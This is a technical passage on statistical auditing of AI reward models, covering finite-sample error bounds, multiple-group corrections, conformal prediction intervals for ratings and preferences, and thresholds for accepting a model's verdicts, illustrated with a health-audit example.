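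Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, replace Hoeffding's exponential with a bet. For each candidate risk $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the losses will be lower than $m$. After case $i$, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by:

$$1 + \lambda_i\,(m - X_i)$$

The gambler may base the stake $\lambda_i$ on earlier cases but not on case $i$, and may never stake enough to go into debt. If $m$ is the true risk, each factor has a mean of exactly 1, so the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The auditor rules out every $m$ against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. Hoeffding's factors have a mean of *at most* 1, so that gambler faces slightly unfavourable odds and takes longer to win. Betting bounds also remain valid if the auditor checks them after every label.

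For a sample size fixed in advance, a bound that Gaffke proposed in 2005 seems to be better still, and Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that it is valid. The auditor adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, 1, to the $n$ observed losses, gives the $n+1$ losses random weights that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely, and computes the weighted average. The bound is the value that this average stays below with probability $1-\delta$. When all the losses are 0 or 1, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

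In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) found that Gaffke's interval was shorter than several betting and concentration intervals in every comparison on simulated data. They also proved that it isn't quite optimal, though the known improvements are tiny. Gaffke's interval requires independent cases. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) notes that it can fail when each case may depend on the previous ones, and develops a betting interval for that setting.

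The methods compare as follows on the 2,000 pairs, at 95% confidence. The betting row uses the best constant stake chosen in hindsight, which is also valid.

| | All errors count 1 | Errors weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Hoeffding | 22.7% | 5.6% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 22.9% | 4.0% |
| Betting | 22.2% | 3.6% |
| Gaffke (Clopper–Pearson for 0/1 losses) | 21.5% | 3.4% |

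For plain pairwise error, there is little reason to use anything but Clopper–Pearson. For weighted losses, Hoeffding's bound is simple enough to check on a pocket calculator, but here its margin is more than five times Gaffke's.

### Eight groups at once

An overall bound of 21.5% doesn't rule out a much higher risk in some part of the log. Suppose the company assigned each prompt to exactly one of eight topics before the audit. The 2,000 pairs then form eight smaller samples of 40 to 900 pairs each.

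These group sizes depend on the random draw, but the bounds still hold. Given that 40 pairs are about teeth, the number of errors among them is binomial with $n = 40$. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that a bound valid for every possible group size is also valid when the size is random.

The harder problem is that if each of the eight bounds fails 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails can be 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure rate by the number of groups $J$, so each bound uses $\delta/J$, here $0.05/8 = 0.00625$. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, 0.05, so all eight hold together with 95% confidence. To include the overall bound in the same guarantee, the auditor divides by nine instead.

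| Topic | Pairs | Errors | Observed | Bound for this group alone | Bound, all eight together | Bound with no errors, all eight together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 900 | 171 | 19.0% | 21.3% | 22.5% | 0.6% |
| Medicines | 400 | 76 | 19.0% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 1.3% |
| Nutrition | 250 | 46 | 18.4% | 22.9% | 25.3% | 2.0% |
| Mental health | 180 | 54 | 30.0% | 36.1% | 39.2% | 2.8% |
| Pregnancy | 110 | 22 | 20.0% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 4.5% |
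| Skin | 70 | 14 | 20.0% | 29.5% | 34.4% | 7.0% |
| Sleep | 50 | 10 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 37.5% | 9.7% |
| Teeth | 40 | 7 | 17.5% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 11.9% |

The reward model's observed error is lowest on teeth, but its bound there is one of the highest. The last column depends only on the sample sizes, so the auditor could have filled it in before anyone labelled a pair. If the company needs a bound below 10% for every topic, the audit is certain to fail for teeth, because even 40 correct verdicts out of 40 give a bound of 11.9%. Accepting 90% confidence instead of 95% would only reduce that bound to 10.4%.

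The correction accounts for only part of this. For teeth, it raises the bound from 30.4% to 37.0%, but the uncorrected bound was already 13 points above the observed error because there are only 40 pairs.

Published evaluations of reward models often have groups of this size. Even a perfect score on the 160 precise-instruction prompts in the benchmark by Malik and colleagues would give an upper bound of 2.9% on the error, after correcting for the benchmark's six domains. *DualEval* (2026) compared reward models with human preferences in four domains, using 120 to 376 pairs in each. Its better reward model had an error of 12.5% on the 120 mathematics pairs, which gives an upper bound of 18.6% even without correcting for the four domains.

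### Holm's method and its price

Often the company only needs to know which topics have error rates below some limit, say 25%. With the Bonferroni bounds, symptoms and medicines pass, and nutrition narrowly fails because its upper bound is 25.3%.

Holm's method can certify more groups than Bonferroni at the same confidence. For each group, the auditor computes a p-value, $F(k;n,0.25)$, which is the chance of $k$ or fewer errors if the true risk were exactly 25%. The auditor then sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\delta/8$, the next with $\delta/7$, the next with $\delta/6$ and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Symptoms has a p-value far below 0.001, and medicines has 0.0027, so both pass. Nutrition has 0.0082, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00625 but just below $0.05/6 = 0.0083$, so it passes too. The next p-value, for pregnancy, is far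 above its threshold of 0.01, so the procedure stops.

The thresholds can relax as groups pass while the probability of wrongly certifying any group stays at most $\delta$. Suppose $m$ of the eight groups have a risk above 25%. When the procedure first wrongly certifies one of these, it has certified at most $8-m$ other groups, so the threshold at that moment is at most $\delta/m$. Each of the $m$ bad groups has a p-value that small with probability at most $\delta/m$, and these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. The argument doesn't need the groups to be independent.

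However, Holm's method provides verdicts rather than useful bounds. Some confidence bounds match its verdicts, but *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Test Procedures* (2024) notes that for the groups that pass, these bounds are informative only if every group passes. Otherwise they equal the limit. The Holm certificate for symptoms would therefore be "below 25%", while Bonferroni gives 22.5%. The same paper proposes a compromise that always gives informative bounds and has more power than Bonferroni.

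Holm's extra power may also make little practical difference. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) compared Holm with Bonferroni in 432 cases where the auditor had to find alarm policies that met a safety limit. Holm certified more policies in 108 cases, but it never certified a policy where Bonferroni certified none. Bonferroni seems the better default for a reward model audit, because readers usually want to know how high each group's error rate could be. The auditor must choose between the two before seeing the results.

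### The gap between two groups

The reward model's observed error is 11 points higher on mental health than on symptoms. Some of this could be chance. To bound the true gap by subtraction, as described earlier, the auditor gives half of $\delta$ to each topic's bound, so each has 97.5% confidence:

$$R_g - R_h \le U_g(\delta/2) - L_h(\delta/2)$$

To get the lower bound $L$, the auditor computes an upper bound on the share of correct verdicts and subtracts it from 1. The upper bound on the gap is then 37.3% minus 16.5%, or 20.8 points. Swapping which error rate is bounded from above and which from below gives a lower bound on the gap of 23.4% minus 21.7%, or 1.7 points. The reward model is therefore worse on mental health by between 1.7 and 20.8 points. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

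This assumes the auditor planned to compare these two topics. If the auditor picked mental health because it looked worst, the calculation needs a further correction, described in the section on guarantees for many groups.

Subtracting separate bounds is simple but gives a wider range than necessary, because it allows for bad luck in both groups at once. The bell-curve formula instead adds the variances of the two error rates and gives a range of 5 to 17 points, but without a finite-sample guarantee. Exact methods for differences are meant to give a narrower range than subtraction while keeping that guarantee. *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* (2019) works from the exact distribution of the observed difference, and *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023) searches for nearly the shortest valid interval in small samples.

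No method can estimate a gap precisely when the groups are very small. In an example from *Practical Valid Inferences*, 5 of 9 cases succeed in one group and 7 of 7 in the other. The observed difference is 44 percentage points, and the exact interval runs from 0.5 to 75 points. In the health audit, the reward model does slightly better on teeth than on symptoms in the sample, but the auditor can certify only that it is at most 16.3 points worse on teeth. Observing no gap in a group of 40 is very weak evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

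### How often an audit can succeed

A valid bound may still be too high to support a certificate. Priye and colleagues call the chance that an audit does produce the desired certificate its *availability*, and show that it can be computed before anyone collects labels. Let $e^*$ be the largest number of errors at which the group would still pass:

$$e^* = \max\{k : F(k;n,\alpha) \le \delta/J\}$$

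If the true risk is $r$, the group passes with probability $F(e^*;n,r)$. In 432 simulated settings, this probability differed from the observed pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

Priye and colleagues then worked out how many cases each group needs for an 80% chance of a certificate, with a limit of 10% and 95% confidence across all groups:

| Groups | True error | Cases needed per group |
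|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Increasing the number of groups from one to 500 multiplies the cases needed in each group by just over three. With fifty groups, increasing the true error rate from 5% to 9% multiplies the cases needed in each group by 30. The total across all fifty groups is 22,500 labels at 5% error and about 670,000 at 9%.

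A bell-curve approximation, which is within about 10% of the exact figures here, shows where the difference comes from:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_{1-\delta/J}\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + z_{0.8}\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{\alpha-r}\right)^2$$

Here $z_q$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of the standard normal distribution lies. The number of groups affects only $z_{1-\delta/J}$, which rises slowly because the distribution's tails are thin, from 1.6 for one group to 3.1 for fifty and 3.7 for 500. The formula divides by the square of the margin $\alpha - r$, so cutting the margin from 5 points to 1 multiplies the sample size by 25. The higher variance at 9% error accounts for most of the remaining increase.

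So a developer who wants guarantees for many groups will usually save more labels by improving the reward model or accepting a looser limit than by dropping a few groups. A developer who sets the limit just above the error rate seen in testing will probably not get a certificate, even if the reward model's true error rate is within the limit.

The health company could have done this calculation before its audit. Suppose the true risk is 20% for every topic and the limit is 25%. With the Bonferroni correction, symptoms passes if it has at most 192 errors in 900 pairs, which gives it an 85% chance of passing. Medicines has a 43% chance, nutrition 24% and teeth only 3%. The company therefore learns almost nothing about how well the reward model handles teeth if that topic fails the audit.

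### What merging groups gains and hides

Small groups can be merged to get a tighter bound. Pregnancy, skin, sleep and teeth together have 270 pairs and 53 errors. With five groups instead of eight, each bound uses $0.05/5 = 0.01$, and the bound for the merged group is 25.9%. Separately, the four topics have bounds between 31.1% and 37.5%. Merging also helps the other groups. For example, nutrition's p-value of 0.0082 now passes the plain Bonferroni correction because it is below 0.01.

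But the merged certificate limits only the average error rate, so it gives no useful guarantee for teeth alone. If teeth make up 15% of the merged cases in the log, as they do in the sample, the reward model could be wrong about every pair on teeth and 13% of the others, and the average would be 25.9%.

Merging groups does the least harm when the company would treat the merged topics alike anyway, and the most when the groups are patients or users with a claim to equal treatment. Priye and colleagues argue that named, fairness-sensitive or legally defined groups should keep their boundaries, or that the designer should declare in advance which merges are allowed. They studied systems that act only when a confidence score is high enough, and measured the share of all cases that the system could handle under a certificate. On a dataset of user requests in 18 scenarios, forbidding merges across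 scenarios reduced this share by 17 to 25 percentage points. Even with methods that respected the boundaries, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios on average had any certified group.

Finer groups can help such systems, because each group can have its own threshold. For a film recommender with a 20% error limit, splitting the cases into two groups raised the certified share from 65% to 79%, but splitting them into 18 groups lowered it to 47%. Choosing thresholds from held-out data needs its own guarantee, which a later section provides.

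An algorithm could also search for the best way to merge groups. Priye and colleagues found that an algorithm given the true error rates could raise the certified share by 16 points on average, compared with simply making the groups about equal in size. An algorithm that estimated the error rates from data gained only half a point, because it tended to choose merges that looked good by luck. Using one part of the planning data to propose merges and another to choose among them raised the gain to 6 points, but most of this advantage disappeared when the comparison was with a method that balanced the groups in a random order. Whichever method the auditor uses, the labels used to choose the merges can't also be used to certify the result.

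A less intrusive option is to keep all the groups and divide $\delta$ unequally. The Bonferroni argument holds as long as the shares add up to at most $\delta$. In the health audit, the auditor could give nutrition a larger share than symptoms, which would pass with almost any share. Priye and colleagues report an average gain of 4 points when the true error rates are known, and 1 point when they are estimated from one noisy planning sample. Groups with smaller shares get looser bounds. As with merging, the auditor has to fix the shares before seeing the certification labels.

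To certify the reward model on teeth, the company has to collect more labels on that topic. With eight groups and a true error rate of 20% on teeth, it would need about 800 pairs for an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is below the 25% limit. Only one pair in fifty concerns teeth, so the auditor should draw these pairs directly from that topic instead of enlarging the whole sample to 40,000. The sample will then no longer have the same mix of topics as the log, so the estimate of the overall error rate has to weight each topic by its share of the log.

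## Conformal intervals for scores and sets for preferences

Conformal prediction gives each new case its own interval of plausible ratings, or set of plausible preferences, and guarantees how often these contain the human label. Knowing only that a reward model is wrong on at most 21.5% of pairs doesn't help anyone decide how far to trust a particular score. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained reward model and a held-out sample.

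### The procedure

Suppose nurses rate answers from 0 to 10, and the health company wants an interval that contains the nurse's rating of a new answer 90% of the time, so $\alpha = 0.1$. Let $z$ be a prompt with its answer, and $v$ the nurse's rating.

1. On separate data, fit a reward model $r(z)$ that predicts ratings. A raw Bradley–Terry score won't do by itself, because it has no fixed scale.
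2. For each of the $n$ held-out answers, compute a number $s(z,v)$ that measures how badly the rating fits the prediction. The literature calls it the nonconformity score, but *misfit* is shorter and harder to confuse with the reward model's score. The simplest misfit is the distance $|v - r(z)|$.
3. Sort the $n$ misfits and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

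4. For a new answer, keep every rating whose misfit is at most the threshold:

$$C(z) = \{\, v : s(z,v) \le q \,\}$$

With 100 held-out answers, $k$ is 91 (90.9 rounded up). If the 91st smallest misfit is 1.8 points, a new answer with a predicted rating of 6.5 gets the interval from 4.7 to 8.3.

### Why the intervals cover

The proof is a matter of counting ranks. Put the new answer's misfit in a list with the 100 old ones. If it is no larger than the threshold, at most 90 old misfits lie below it, so it ranks 91st or lower in the list of 101. If it is larger than the threshold, at least 91 old misfits lie below it, so it ranks 92nd or higher. The interval therefore contains the nurse's rating exactly when the new misfit has one of the 91 lowest ranks. Under exchangeability, and without ties, all 101 ranks are equally likely, so

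$$P\big(v_{\text{new}} \in C(z_{\text{new}})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{91}{101} \approx 90.1\%$$

Rounding up ensures that $k/(n+1)$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise the coverage. The "+1" in the formula for $k$ accounts for the new case. An auditor who left it out would take the 90th misfit and get coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%.

When the sample is so small that $k$ exceeds $n$, there is no $k$-th smallest misfit, so the method returns the whole rating scale. To be narrower than that, a 90% interval needs at least 9 held-out answers and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

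The proof does not depend on the quality of the reward model. A poor model has larger misfits, so its intervals are wider, but their coverage is the same. However, the developer has to stop changing the model before anyone uses the held-out sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that misfits on the training data are usually too small, because the model has adapted to those labels. They also show that the training data can come from a different source, provided the held-out and new cases are exchangeable once the model is fixed. The company could therefore train on public preference data and calibrate on its own nurses' ratings.

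Full conformal prediction, an older version, doesn't set any data aside. It retrains the model with the new case included, once for every label the case might have. A reward model with billions of parameters would require a training run for each possible rating of each new answer, so nearly everyone uses the split version.

### How coverage varies with the sample

The 90% is a marginal guarantee, so the true coverage of one auditor's threshold may be higher or lower. If the draws are independent and the misfits have a continuous distribution, the spread of that coverage is known exactly.

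Let $F(t)$ be the share of new cases with a misfit of at most $t$. The true coverage of the auditor's threshold is then $F(q)$. Applying $F$ to each held-out misfit turns it into a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and doesn't change the order. The true coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, whatever the reward model and whatever the data. It is at most $c$ only if at least $k$ of those numbers are, so:

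$$P\big(F(q) \le c\big) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}c^i(1-c)^{n-i}$$

This is the distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, the marginal guarantee again, and its variance is:

$$\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$$

| | 100 held-out cases | 1,000 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit used as threshold | 91st | 901st |
| Average coverage | 90.1% | 90.0% |
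| Standard deviation across samples | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Middle 90% of samples | 84.8% to 94.5% | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| Misfit needed for 90% coverage with 95% confidence | 96th | 916th |
| Average coverage with that threshold | 95.0% | 91.5% |

Ten times as many labels reduce the spread by a factor of about three. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the lower tail of the distribution gives the frequency of bad samples. With 100 cases, about one sample in eighteen leads to true coverage below 85%.

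The same formula also gives a high-probability guarantee. The auditor raises $k$ until the chance of coverage below 90% is at most 5%, which produces the last two rows of the table. This requires aiming for average coverage of 95% with 100 cases, but only 91.5% with 1,000.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the Beta distribution from ranks in a similar way. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when misfits can tie, coverage tends to be at least as high as the Beta distribution implies. Independence matters, though, as in the earlier example of a log with only 20 unacceptable answers.

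Researchers usually check coverage on a finite test set, which adds a second source of randomness. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the Beta-binomial distribution of the measured coverage. With 100 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so measuring 85% coverage in a single test is weak evidence of a mistake.

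### Two answers, four possible sets

For a preference between answers A and B, the possible sets are {A}, {B}, both answers or neither. Liu, Xu and colleagues use $-\log p$ as the misfit of the label A and $-\log(1-p)$ as the misfit of B, where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. Keeping the labels with misfit at most $q$ is then the same as keeping those with probability at least $t = e^{-q}$.

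Suppose the held-out sample gives a cut-off of 30%. A pair where A has an 80% chance of winning gets the set {A}, because B's 20% is too low. A pair where A has a 60% chance gets {A, B}. With a cut-off of 70%, the first pair still gets {A}, but the second gets an empty set, since neither answer reaches 70%. A single cut-off cannot produce both empty sets and sets with two answers.

Empty sets appear when the reward model is more accurate than the target requires. If it picks the right answer 95% of the time and the target is 90%, always returning the higher-scoring answer would exceed the target coverage, so the method lowers coverage by returning empty sets for the least certain pairs. An empty set is always wrong, so replacing it with the higher-scoring answer can only raise coverage. The auditor can do that, or follow Liu, Xu and colleagues and treat an empty set as if both answers were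 possible.

The more common problem is a reward model whose accuracy is below the target coverage. Suppose it agrees with the nurses on 750 of 1,000 pairs. At 90% coverage, only 100 sets may miss the nurse's choice, but the model gets 250 pairs wrong, so the sets for at least 150 of those pairs must include both answers. The number is that low only if the model's 150 least confident verdicts are all wrong.

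A more realistic model might have 400 pairs with a large score gap and 20 errors, 300 with a medium gap and 80 errors, and 300 with a small gap and 150 errors. The method then returns both answers for all 300 pairs with a small gap, and the other 700 sets contain the 100 permitted misses. If the size of the gap has nothing to do with errors, even more pairs have to get both answers:

| Relation between score gap and errors | Sets with both answers | Sets with one answer | Share of one-answer sets that are wrong |
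|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps are exactly the errors | 150 | 850 | 11.8% |
| Errors are more common at small gaps | 300 | 700 | 14.3% |
| No relation | 600 | 400 | 25.0% |

All three rows have 90% coverage. Sets with both answers always contain the right one, so all the misses fall on one-answer sets, and their error rate is above 10% in every row. When gaps are unrelated to errors, a one-answer set is no more reliable than the model's ordinary verdict.

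Accuracies around 75% are not unusual for preference data, partly because annotators disagree. If nurses split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, even the best possible reward model would have to return both to include the preferred one 90% of the time. A two-answer set can therefore mean that the model hasn't learned which answer people prefer or that people disagree, and these cases can't be distinguished from the set alone.

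### Intervals for a reward model's ratings

If the misfit is the plain distance, every answer gets an interval of the same width. In the nurses' example, the interval is 3.6 points wide for both a routine question about paracetamol and one about a rare drug interaction. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model whose intervals vary in width.

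The model predicts several quantiles for the rating of each answer. These divide the rating scale into $K$ bins, each of which should contain the rating with probability $1/K$. The bins are narrow where the model expects the rating to fall and wide elsewhere. For each held-out answer and each number $m$, take the shortest stretch of $m$ neighbouring bins. The misfit is the smallest $m$ for which this stretch contains the actual rating. The conformal threshold $\hat m$ is therefore a number of bins, and the interval for a new answer is its own shortest stretch of $\hat m$ bins. With 20 bins and accurate quantiles, about 18 bins are enough for 90% coverage, but an overconfident model needs more.

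The true label in these experiments is the rating recorded in the dataset: helpfulness in HelpSteer, an overall score in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. An AI model produced the UltraFeedback ratings, so coverage on that dataset means agreement with that model rather than with human raters.

Pan and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is the ordinary marginal guarantee, which holds at any sample size under exchangeability. Its proof assumes that each longer stretch contains the shorter ones, which can fail when the predicted distribution has two peaks. If five bins have widths of 1, 5, 5, 1.2 and 1.2, the shortest single bin is the first, but the shortest pair is the last two. A rating in the first bin then has a misfit of 1 but falls outside the two-bin interval. The developer can fix this by returning the union of the shortest stretches of up to $\hat m$ bins.

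The second theorem concerns *conditional coverage*, which means 90% coverage for each prompt and answer. A developer would want this before treating a narrow interval as a sign that a score is reliable. But the theorem is only asymptotic. It requires independent draws, a distribution of ratings with a single peak, learned quantiles that converge to the true ones, and a held-out sample that grows without limit. Nobody can verify the convergence from a few thousand ratings, so a certificate can include the first theorem but not the second.

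The main experiments test whether predictions with narrow intervals are more accurate, not whether the intervals reach 90% coverage. Pan and colleagues took the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how well the reward model predicted their ratings. On HelpSteer, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) was 0.54 for this half and 0.36 for a randomly chosen half. Plain split conformal prediction reached only 0.38, as expected, because its basic form gives every answer the same interval width. The best competing methods reached 0.53, so most of the benefit comes from having any reasonable estimate of uncertainty.

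Pan and colleagues intend the interval widths for reinforcement learning, where their method gives less weight to scores with wide ones. They acknowledge that the held-out ratings come from the training distribution and that a policy may move away from it.

### Success estimates for steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a line of a mathematical proof, and developers often read its score as the probability that the solution will end correctly. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that these scores usually overestimate this probability, especially for weak language models and hard problems.

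Park and colleagues label partial solutions without human annotators. They have the language model continue each partial solution eight times and count how many continuations reach the correct answer. The label is a noisy estimate of the success probability. A partial solution with a true success probability of 10% fails in all eight continuations 43% of the time. A conformal interval calibrated on these labels would cover the observed share of successes in eight attempts, which can differ from the true probability.

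Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of the reward model on partial solutions to 500 problems so that it predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction towards a cautious lower limit. The Brier score, here the mean squared difference between the predicted and observed success rates, fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for solutions by Llama 3.2 1B to a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. It fell from 0.41 to 0.07 for solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to harder competition problems.

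The lower limit then determines how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $C = 99\%$, this is 7 attempts when $p = 0.5$ and 21 when $p = 0.2$, after rounding up. With the original scores, the system nearly always stopped after one attempt. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 85.4% of the standard problems when it always made 64 attempts, and 83.7% with the recalibrated scores, which used less than a quarter as many samples.

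These improvements are measured, and a finite-sample guarantee would need a conformal correction. The auditor would compute how far the predicted 10% quantile exceeds the observed success rate on each held-out case, take the $k$-th smallest excess, and subtract it from every new prediction. Park and colleagues use this conformal result in their proof but don't adjust their quantile predictions. Their theorem replaces the nominal 10% failure rate with a larger one that depends on the held-out data, so it doesn't guarantee that the predicted 10% quantile is too high at most 10% of the time.

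The theorem also states its bound for each individual problem, but the conformal step supports the bound only on average across problems. The theorem also assumes that the reward model always recognizes a correct solution when one is present, which no real reward model does.

A model that learns each quantile separately can predict a 20% quantile below its 10% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this with optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. In one dimension, the solution is always an increasing function, so the predicted quantiles can't cross. The developer can also get any quantile, such as the 3% one, without retraining.

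The labels are again success rates over repeated continuations. Compared with the original scores, the new method cut the Brier score by an average of 44% on the standard problems and 66% on the competition problems. Separately learned quantiles cut it by 25% and 47%. The results on the standard problems include the data used for training, so the competition results are better evidence. The comparison also uses a simplified version of the earlier method that trains only one layer on top of the reward model, whereas Park and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the model's inner layers.

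Quantiles can be in the right order and still all be too high. The transport method has no conformal step, so it has no finite-sample coverage guarantee. An auditor with fresh held-out cases could add the same conformal correction to it.

### Intervals for the ratings of model judges

Many developers skip preference training and prompt a language model to grade answers, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. The grade plays the same role as a reward model's score. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods with three such judges. They used the log-probabilities that the judge assigned to the grades from 1 to 5 to build intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. The human rating was the mean of three people's ratings for summaries and an annotation of overall quality for reasoning tasks.

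The experiments used 30 random splits of each dataset, with half the data for calibration and half for testing. On 1,600 news summaries, most methods came close to the target coverage, but interval widths varied a lot with the quality being judged. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, R2CCP's intervals averaged 0.69 points wide for factual consistency, with 90.9% coverage, and 2.62 points wide for coherence, with 89.6% coverage. The scale is only 4 points wide, so the coherence intervals rule out little.

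On the reasoning datasets, with about 200 cases each, many methods fell well short. R2CCP covered about 85% of the ratings with GPT-4o mini, and another method covered only 70% on one dataset with Qwen 2.5 72B. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the samples were too small for good calibration, and show that coverage rose towards 90% as the calibration set grew.

A small sample can't be the whole explanation, however, because the rank proof holds at every sample size. Fewer cases make coverage vary more between splits, but its average over random splits should still be at least 90%. Averaging 30 splits leaves a chance error of only about one point, so shortfalls of 5 to 20 points suggest that some part of the procedure didn't meet the conditions of the proof. A method may have used the same cases to fit its model and to set its threshold. Approximations in computing the intervals could also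 contribute, since many of the missed ratings lay just outside an endpoint.

Sheng and colleagues deal with these near misses by moving the endpoints to possible ratings. Shrinking an interval from [2.2, 3.9] to [3, 3] leaves coverage unchanged because it removes no whole-number rating, and expanding it to [2, 4] cannot lower coverage. The adjustment helped considerably in practice, raising coverage from 86% to 96% for one method and dataset. But it cannot make an invalid procedure valid. After adjustment, one method designed for ordered ratings still covered only 14% of the fluency ratings when GPT-4o mini was the judge. An auditor should therefore check coverage on fresh cases even when a method is called conformal.

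The midpoints of the intervals were much closer to the human ratings than the judges' own grades were. For fluency, the mean squared error of GPT-4o mini fell from 3.9 to 0.44. Most of this improvement probably comes from using human labels to correct for a judge that grades too harshly or too generously. The midpoints ranked the summaries only somewhat better, with a rank correlation of about 0.33 instead of 0.22. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the midpoints.

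### What the width means

Width, or set size, is a fair way to compare two models on the same cases at the same coverage, because the better predictor can usually reach that coverage with smaller sets. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare set sizes this way for rankings of six answers, which have 720 possible orders. They used the rankings recorded in the public dataset Nectar as the true labels, calibrated on 1,500 prompts and tested on 3,000. Their training method produced sets 2.8% smaller on average than ordinary direct preference optimization did, with almost the same pairwise accuracy (66.6% against 66.5%). The coverage guarantee is finite-sample, but the small reduction in set size is an experimental result.

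Using width to decide which individual scores to trust is riskier, because the marginal guarantee doesn't ensure that hard-to-judge answers get wider intervals. Suppose one answer in nine is hard to judge. Coverage of 95% on the easy answers and 50% on the hard ones still averages to 90%. If a reward model misjudges answers containing medical slang but assigns them low uncertainty, their intervals will be narrow and in the wrong place.

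Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, argue that the width of a conformal set is a sign of reliability. Four model judges graded 240 news summaries, eight for each of 30 articles, on four qualities. The true label was the average human rating, rounded to a whole number. The conformal sets met the 90% target for every judge and quality, and often exceeded it because the misfits were whole numbers and many were tied. Across all the data, the width of a set correlated with the judge's actual error at 0.58. Gupta and Kumar conclude that a developer can use width to identify individual summaries that are hard to judge.

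The correlation is much weaker within each quality: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. The pooled correlation seems largely to reflect differences between the qualities. On average, sets for fluency contained nearly all five grades, and sets for relevance contained about three. The average set size is useful for deciding which qualities to leave to a machine, but it doesn't identify the bad grades within any of them.

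Gupta and Kumar use the distance between the judge's grade and the human rating as the misfit, so the set contains every grade within $q$ points of the judge's. With $q = 1$, a grade of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4}, and a grade of 5 gives {4, 5} because the scale stops at 5. For a given threshold $q$, the set's size depends only on the judge's grade, so two summaries with the same grade get sets of the same size even if one is simple and the other is hard to understand.

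Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to give large sets to the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 for three of the four qualities. They read this as evidence that set size measures the difficulty of the text, but the correlations could equally arise because the judges give similar grades. They suggest accepting a grade when its set contains at most two values and considering human annotation when it contains all five. With $q = 1$, this rule accepts only the grades 1 and 5, and always accepts them. Those may be the judge's most accurate or least accurate grades. The 90% coverage guarantee doesn't determine which, because it averages over all sets and not just the ones the rule accepts.

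## Setting a threshold for when to accept the reward model's verdict

The health company can accept the reward model's verdict only when the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, and send the remaining pairs to nurses. The auditor has to choose $\lambda$, and a higher value is more cautious.

The company could limit either of two error rates. Suppose it accepts 500 of 1,000 verdicts, and 40 of those 500 are wrong. Accepted errors then make up 4% of all pairs, but the *selective error*, the error rate among accepted verdicts, is 8%. The first rate is much easier to control, because raising $\lambda$ can remove accepted errors but never add them.

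### Limiting accepted errors as a share of all pairs

Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the company would accept the verdict on pair $i$ and the verdict is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control, the marginal method from the opening section, averages this loss over the $n$ held-out pairs to get $\hat R_n(\lambda)$. It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

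Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for errors. The formula counts the new pair as having that loss.

The reward model from the previous section made 20 errors among 400 pairs with a large score gap, 80 among 300 with a medium gap and 150 among 300 with a small gap. With a target of 5%, the formula allows 49 accepted errors, because $(49+1)/1001$ is just below 0.05. If the errors are spread evenly within each band, the company can accept all the large-gap verdicts and roughly the top third of the medium-gap ones by score gap, about 510 in total.

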